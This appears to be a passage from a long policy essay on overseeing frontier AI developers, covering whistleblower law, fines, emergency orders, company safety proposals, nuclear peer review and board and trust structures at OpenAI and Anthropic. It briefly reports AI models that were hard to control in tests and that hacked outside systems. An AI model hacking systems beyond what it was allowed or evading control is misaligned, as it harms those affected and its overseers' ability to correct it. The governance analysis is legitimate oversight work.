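David Robinson left OpenAI about a month later. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. In an essay in The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI's method of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety practices.

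Robinson's criticism deserves weight because he knew how OpenAI wrote those reports, but readers of the essay cannot use his criticism to check any particular report. An employee in that position who knew a report was misleading could use a protected disclosure to tell the attorney general what evidence was missing, without publishing it.

In November, employees made their concerns public without resigning. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models far more powerful than the public ones and hard to control even in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep such models inside the companies, offer narrower products or stop training stronger ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI responded that new safety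 requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

This many sources are more convincing than one, but outsiders still can't see the tests they described. The sources also took a risk, because SB 53 does not expressly protect conversations with reporters. Bot Mutiny notes earlier reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

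### Trade secrets and false alarms

Developers can fairly object that an employee's report might expose training methods to a competitor, or dangerous instructions to a terrorist. The laws reduce this risk by protecting only reports made to managers and authorities. A 2016 federal law also gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or lawyer to report a suspected legal violation. It doesn't clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, though SB 53 protects covered employees who report such dangers.

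The federal bill makes it harder to keep sensitive information confidential because it protects disclosures to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and not all of their offices are equipped to guard information about a frontier model. A safer design would name one office with secure systems and technical staff to receive disclosures. The engineer could tell that office that a first test exists, when it ran and where the company keeps the results, without copying anything. The office would need the power to demand those results from the company.

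Insiders can also be wrong. The engineer may not know that another team repeated the original test properly and fixed the fault. An employee who expects to lose their job might exaggerate a concern to gain protection, although SB 53 lets the company prove it had other grounds for the firing.

Rewards could add to the false alarms, but in an earlier version of their study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government helped detection without increasing frivolous suits. Reporting a concern to the SEC costs less than suing, and the agency received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. An AI office would need staff who could quickly set aside bulk reports like those.

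The law should still protect employees who make honest mistakes, because an employee who must be certain will usually wait too long to report. SB 53 is inconsistent. It opens the internal channel to any covered employee who acts in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief. As LawAI points out, someone could use the channel as intended, lose their anonymity and have no claim under that section.

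EU whistleblower law offers a way to combine confidential reports with public warnings. It generally protects people who go public if they first reported to the authorities and got no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public immediately if the danger is imminent. Under a similar rule for AI, the engineer could tell a journalist about the hidden test if the attorney general ignored it, while withholding details that would help someone make a virus. Three months may be too long when a developer plans to release the model in a week, so the rule would need to give authorities only days to act on reports about an upcoming launch.

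## What happens after a bad finding

Suppose the attorney general reads the engineer's report and confirms that the developer hid the failed test. The launch is ready, and correcting the model would take three months. Whether the developer waits will depend largely on what the authorities can do to it if it doesn't.

### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

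*q* × *P* > *A*

Here *q* is the chance that the authorities catch and penalise a breach, *P* is the penalty, and *A* is what the company gains from the breach.

A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about $13.7 million a day. California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, equals less than two hours of that revenue. A fine of $10 million for each day of a breach would take almost three-quarters of the developer's daily revenue until the breach ended.

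If the new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, launching it 90 days early would bring in about $123 million, ignoring costs. If the developer had an even chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed about $247 million to deter the launch. The table shows the largest fine for a first breach lasting 90 days, assuming the authorities count it as one violation.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Fine for the 90-day breach | Who enforces it | Power to stop a dangerous model |
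|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | State attorney general | None specified |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | $1 million | State attorney general | None specified |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | $1 million | State attorney general | None specified |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | $150 million | European Commission | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
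| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | $90 million, or $900 million for defying an order | US attorney general, and for the lower fine also state attorneys general who opt in | Emergency order |

At those odds, launching early would be profitable under every rule except an emergency order. The EU's fine would deter the company only if *q* were above about 82 percent. But the European Commission can also make a company withdraw a model, which reduces *A*. If it did so after five days, the early launch would have earned about $7 million, and a much smaller fine would deter the company.

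Illinois's fines match New York's, but they may deter more because Illinois's yearly outside audits make a breach easier to catch. Illinois's penalty for failing to file a required disclosure is much weaker. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives a maximum of $1,000 a day, which the developer in the example earns in about six seconds.

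Besides fines, a breach may lead customers to leave, investors to sue, and prosecutors to count each misleading statement as a separate violation. The FRONTIER Act would also allow up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully directs a violation of an emergency order. A manager might take that more seriously than a fine the company pays.

Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that penalties rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. A fixed fine that a large developer barely notices could badly hurt a small one, and scaling fines to revenue would remove much of that difference.

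### Who has to prove what

Before 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937, a liquid antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. The FDA could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none.

Congress then required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But a company could start selling if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, initially 60 days. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60-day period. The FDA had still not approved the drug when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962, Congress ended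 approval by default and also required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. In the virus case, nobody knows whether four dangerous answers in fifty would let an amateur start an epidemic. A rule like the one for drugs would keep the model off the market until the developer showed that they wouldn't, while emergency orders would leave it on sale until the government showed that they might.

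Requiring developers to prove that their models are safe could cause long delays. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says a drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory process, far longer than a frontier model stays at the frontier. Drug companies can run trials with an agreed method, but nobody has an agreed way to show that a frontier model is safe, so a strict requirement to prove safety could amount to a ban. Requiring the government to prove danger is too lenient, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

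### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would put the burden on the government. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use in these steps:

1. The Secretary concludes that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO (one of the licensed auditors) that reaches this conclusion about a very large developer must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary can act without a referral.
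2. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
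4. To continue the restriction, the Secretary issues a final order with written findings and reasons. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, then on appeal. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn it if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

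Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March and the developer requested a hearing on 11 March. The Secretary would have until 10 April to decide and until 15 April to issue a final order, which could remain in effect until mid-July. The developer could not ask a court to review the evidence until the final order was issued, though it could raise constitutional objections earlier.

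The power covers even models that a company uses only internally. An order would normally extend to modified versions of the restricted model and to later models trained largely on its answers, so a company could not escape the order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of issuing an order and lift it once the danger had passed.

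The main weakness is the trigger. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says "imminent" means a present or impending catastrophic risk. In the virus case, the Secretary would have to argue that the model's answers gave help that was not publicly available and could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. Four transcripts might not be enough evidence, and someone might have used the answers by the time better evidence existed.

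Findings of less urgent dangers seem to bring weaker consequences. The bill's fines for very large developers appear to cover withholding access, failing to report and misrepresenting facts, but they do not clearly cover failing to fix a fault that an IVO has found. A developer could perhaps publish an unfavorable assessment, submit a plan that the IVO rejects, and carry on.

The hearing is also not fully independent, because the Secretary who issued the order would decide the case or choose the officer who hears it. The bill would make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a model as an imminent catastrophic risk. It came six weeks after a government directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reported.

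### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans eight days apart in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and remain liable for severe harm.

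If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. This rule resembles the one for drugs that Congress abandoned in 1962. If three companies submitted models in the same week and CAISI had time to test only two, the third model could reach the public untested.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security + Technology commentary with the same title as OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI's plan partly addresses this problem, since the evaluations would become mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. A deadline also stops an understaffed agency from holding up a useful model indefinitely. Drug regulation offers another remedy.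 Since 1992, the FDA has charged companies fees to pay for more reviewers and has aimed to finish reviews by set dates, but missing a date does not allow a drug onto the market.

Anthropic's plan would let the government stop a release. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which need the FAA's approval before they carry passengers, and wanted outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. Anthropic's framework lists four grounds on which an agency could act:

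- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the fault, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The first three grounds shift part of the burden to the developer, because the agency could act against a missing or superficial evaluation without proving that the model was dangerous.

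Anthropic also offers ways to limit the agency's power. The agency might have to ask a court for each remedy, or it might not be allowed to act on its own opinion of the risk. The second limit would protect developers from a hostile official, but if a lenient evaluator wrongly passed a model, the agency could do nothing as long as the evaluation looked thorough. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, which would reduce that danger.

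In his November essay, Amodei went further, proposing that government block internal training as well as releases when a model passes a capability threshold without matching safety and security measures. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, before a significantly stronger model could help improve its successors. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, calls the blocking powers close to a licence to train, because government could use them without an imminent danger. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment.

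OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day. According to Parekh, they called for limiting how capable superintelligent AI becomes and raising the limits only as safeguards are proven, and they disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. But they named no one to enforce the limits, so a company that broke them would face no set penalty.

The companies also disagree about state law. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state rules on frontier safety, while Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. Khan worries that if Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI had working tests, the existing penalties could disappear years before the federal system could replace them.

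### Objections from three directions

Some critics think such powers go too far. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) observed that Anthropic's June plan went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Amodei grants that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and that early rules can impose burdens while missing the real dangers. Blocking a safe model also delays any medical research or security work the model would have helped with. Amodei replies that the dangers are now clear enough to regulate, and that the power should cover only the four named risks, with protection against political favouritism. The November plan is harder to defend this way because it would have officials judge models still in training, when there is less evidence about them.

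Others think the plans do too little. A safety group made this complaint about the draft that the FRONTIER Act came from, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power to block models but estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months, and Anthropic's 14-day version by about two weeks. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, and wants to pause AI research while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China.

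Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland's estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, so the exact delays deserve little weight. But the objection doesn't depend on them, because a three-month wait is too short if the necessary safety research takes years.

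The remaining complaint is that strict rules protect the companies already in the lead. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself, let alone that the leading company should set the pace. Khan points out that OpenAI's plan doesn't specify which models need testing or who pays, so audits and evaluations could become a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to build frontier models. OpenAI's Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, turns this concern against differing state laws, warning that they divert money from safety work, especially at small companies.

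High thresholds answer much of this complaint. Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to companies that train models above a set size and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies that qualify. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would equal 2 percent of a $1 billion research budget, which would be an annoyance but is unlikely to keep such a company out of the market.

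The rules could still favour leaders through the design of the tests. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its tests with the companies it measures. If those tests suited the leaders' methods, a challenger with a different approach might fail them or have to wait while CAISI designed new ones. An agency could reduce the problem by publishing its tests for comment and having outsiders validate them.

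### Lawsuits and insurance

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer whether or not a regulator acts. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI laws. OpenAI also opposes blanket protection from liability, but Khan notes that its plan does not specify what standard of care applies or who may sue.

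In a lawsuit, a court can force a company to hand over internal emails, which a regulator may not be able to do. Damages also have no fixed maximum, unlike California's fines, which are capped at $1 million, so they could deter a developer better than fines for moderate harms. But a claimant must usually prove that the company was careless and that this caused the harm. If a terrorist used a model, a textbook and help from a friend, the developer could argue that the attack would have happened without the model.

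Liability can also deter too little when an accident could cause more harm than the developer can pay for, which the legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets faces a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. Preventing the accident is worth $10 billion to society on average, but only $500 million to the company, because it can't lose more than it owns. The company would therefore refuse to buy a $1 billion safeguard that society needs. Mowshowitz and Amodei both conclude that liability is necessary but not sufficient.

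Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for some of its risk before an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But the law caps what they owe, so the public bears the risk of any costs above the cap unless Congress makes the industry pay more.

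### Why peer review worked for nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within nine months, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, spend about two weeks at a plant roughly every two years. They watch operators work, interview staff and grade the plant from 1 to 5.

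INPO, which cannot fine anyone or close a reactor, has relied on peer pressure and financial pressure. It presented its grades at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face others whose companies might suffer if that plant had an accident. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums, so a poor inspection could raise a utility's premiums even if nothing had gone wrong.

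Safety improved considerably. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from roughly seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, also tightened its rules after the accident.

The case of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggests that INPO needed the regulator to make executives heed its criticism. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees recounts that INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the utility's board a severe letter about the company's leadership, and the top executives soon left.

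The utilities cooperated mainly because one more bad accident anywhere could have ended public support for all their reactors, which is what Rees's title refers to. AI developers share some of this risk, since governments might restrict every company's models if one caused a disaster. But a lesser accident could benefit rivals by sending them the company's customers.

The utilities also had little reason to keep secrets from one another. Most had regional monopolies, so a utility in Georgia lost nothing by teaching one in Ohio how to train operators, and state regulators generally let them pass the costs to customers. AI developers, however, compete for the same customers and researchers. Anthropic is unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers inspect its training methods, and cooperation among competitors can also raise antitrust problems. In its plan, OpenAI asks policymakers for legal certainty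 that developers may share safety information.

AI oversight also lacks other conditions that nuclear inspection had. Nuclear inspectors could draw on decades of operating experience to compare reactors of similar design, while AI evaluators still disagree about what a good safety programme looks like. The United States has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a settled power to shut AI developers down, and developers have no general duty to buy insurance against catastrophes.

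Congress could create some of these conditions by requiring developers to carry insurance and share the cost of large accidents, and by giving a regulator power to act when a company ignores a poor grade. Professional evaluators, rather than competitors' staff, could inspect developers and share the grades with every chief executive and insurer, leaving out trade secrets. They should also publish the grades. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) kept its reports confidential to encourage frankness, so people living near a badly run plant could not learn what its inspectors had found.

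## Company boards and trusts as internal checks

Regulators and outside inspectors usually learn about a dangerous model after the company's own managers do. A board of directors can act sooner. In the virus case, a board committee could see the four dangerous answers, question the engineers and hold back the launch, all on the day of the test. The committee would not have to prove imminent danger first, and the company could not withhold the results from it as trade secrets. It could also restrict a model that the company planned to use only internally.

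Directors depend on the company they oversee. Managers control much of the information directors receive, staff can threaten to leave, and investors can refuse to provide billions of dollars in further funding. OpenAI and Anthropic both designed unusual structures to protect their directors from these pressures, but both then had to raise enormous sums from investors.

### The White House accord

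On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

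1. Internal controls monitor what each model can do and how it behaves during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
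4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Banks have long used a similar design, in which the people who assess a control do not run it and can report to the board without going through managers. If a manager hid a failed test, the internal team might find it in the logs and tell the committee.

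None of this is enforceable. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that the accord mentions no consequences for a company that breaks it, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open turning the measures into law.

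David Sacks, a Trump adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the accord was meant to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Basu describes the accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation, and notes that the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's board committee would help only if such warnings could reach it without the executives' approval.

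### How an internal audit function would work

An *internal audit function* is a team inside a company that examines how the company manages risk and reports to the board. Listed companies and banks commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how an AI developer could set one up. The team's head, the chief audit executive, would propose a plan of audits for roughly the next 12 months, and the board would approve it. Professional standards for internal auditors require a new assessment of the company's risks at least once a year, and the profession's guidance recommends reviewing that assessment every quarter.

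Gomez and colleagues sort the audits into three levels:

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor could miss | How quickly findings become outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether tests and filters work | Theft of the model | Quickly |
| System | Access controls, monitoring and incident response | How dangerous the model is | Moderately |
| Governance | Who decides on releases, what they know and who can overrule them | Technical controls that fail in practice | Slowly |

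In the virus case, a model audit would repeat the fifty questions. A system audit would check whether staff could rerun a test and discard the first result, and a governance audit would check whether anyone had told the board. Governance audits are the cheapest, but they can mislead when used alone. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had written risk registers and incident-handling procedures but failed to fix known security flaws that hackers exploited in 2017.

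A developer could staff its internal audit function with its own employees, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees know the company and can work without sending secrets outside, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An employee who recently helped design a control would also have to wait before auditing it. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may also sell consulting to the developer and would need to handle very sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists but reserves the most sensitive files for internal staff. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British bank, moved from a fully outsourced function to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

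Timing audits is a harder problem. Gomez and colleagues report that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of one release would miss the next two or three. They think yearly audits suit governance and stable computer systems, while models may need audits every three to six months after a serious incident or after crossing a threshold. They also suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks, which could finish between two releases but would give less confidence in the result. More frequent audits would take engineers and safety staff away from other work.

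The paper sets out a design and does not test whether internal audits prevent accidents. It found little evidence at the end of 2025 that any outside assurance covered a frontier developer's whole organisation. The EU's code of practice asks companies to make someone responsible for assuring the board that they manage risks properly, but lets them choose how. A good internal audit team could solve the problem of managers filtering what directors hear, but not the problem of directors being afraid to act on bad news.

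### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, needing money for computing power, it created a commercial subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

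The board could therefore dismiss the chief executive whatever the investors thought. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors removed Sam Altman from that post, and the board said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many had also been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and most of the directors who had removed him left.

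An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety, so nobody knows whether the staff would have revolted if the directors had stopped a dangerous model. But the directors had full legal authority and lost anyway, because most of the company's value lay in employees who could leave. They also knew less than directors should. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

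### The conditions of the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business in exchange for shares. Money was a large part of the reason. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, later agreed to invest up to $40 billion, but it could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. However, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, could have gone to court to stop the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

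The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The business became a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of it, and the caps on investors' returns are gone. The attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions:

- The foundation appoints the directors of the commercial company and can remove them.
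- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds.
- The committee's chair may observe the commercial board's meetings but may not sit on that board.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair, must be people who do not sit on the commercial board.

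Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that these protections were stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But many people still sit on both boards, and she thought it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, and is only a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

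### What OpenAI's safety committee has done

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can overrule that decision. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes the committee as having the final say on releases.

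There is no public sign that the committee has ordered a halt. In autumn 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to the company. The committee may have pressed for the delay privately, or managers may have expected it to object. Сизов reported in September that Kolter, whose committee oversaw OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents.

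When he joined the committee, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee does poorly by that standard, because outsiders cannot tell whether it has never needed to stop a model or was afraid to.

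The committee also needs staff who will bring it evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites an August Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the committee would be less exposed to such reorganisations if it had its own internal auditors, whom managers could not reassign.

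### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors.

The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In October 2026 the trust had five seats and four members:

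- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The trustees are distinguished people, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance in general. Christiano, one of the original trustees, left in 2024.

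The trustees have no direct power over models. Anthropic states in its filing that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, so their influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). In the virus case, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, and those directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. This could easily take longer than the week before launch. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

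The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is vacant. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and loops reports that the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. So for at least four months, the shareholders' side would have won a vote that split along these lines.

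Who can change the trust itself is less clear. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter it without the trustees' consent. In early October the trust agreement was still unpublished, and loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust. Turning the trust's special share into an ordinary one required consent from the trust and from large majorities of several classes of shareholders.

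### Control after the share offering

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, describes a new voting structure in which a company owned by the seven co-founders would hold a single Class F share. That share would carry 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the new share was meant to insulate them from outside shareholders.

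Anthropic now has five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and others | At most 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | The co-founders' company | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
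| T | The trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |

According to the filing, people who buy Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' share, and that the founders would keep control even if they gave away 98 percent of their stock. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the Class A holders. The founders' share expires once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave.

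Until then, according to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. This protects Anthropic from a rogue group of trustees and from investors who want to abolish the trust. But Amodei and the other founders in management are among the people the trust is supposed to check, and the employees own stock that may lose value if the trust's directors slow the company down. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff also sided with the chief executive.

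The public has few ways to enforce Anthropic's stated purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties. Nasdaq classifies Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from the rule that most directors must be independent.

### Which powers survived the need for capital

Anthropic completed the offering in November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion. Google paid about $10 billion for shares, and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, paid about $1 billion. Investors bought large amounts of stock that gave them almost no say over the company, although *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) had suggested that its public purpose might lead some of them to value it less. Outside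 investors also lost the board seat that holders of preferred shares had filled before the offering, because the founders' share now decides who gets it.

OpenAI had to give up more when it restructured. Investors got rid of the caps on their returns, and the nonprofit lost its claim to returns above those caps. Directors must now put the mission first only on safety and security matters. The nonprofit kept its power to choose the directors, and its committee gained an explicit right to halt a release, largely because two public officials could have blocked the deal.

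The powers that survived at both companies cost investors nothing until somebody uses them. OpenAI's profit caps would have reduced investors' returns whenever the company did extremely well, while the right to halt a release might go unused for decades. Investors may have accepted that right because they doubted anyone would use it.

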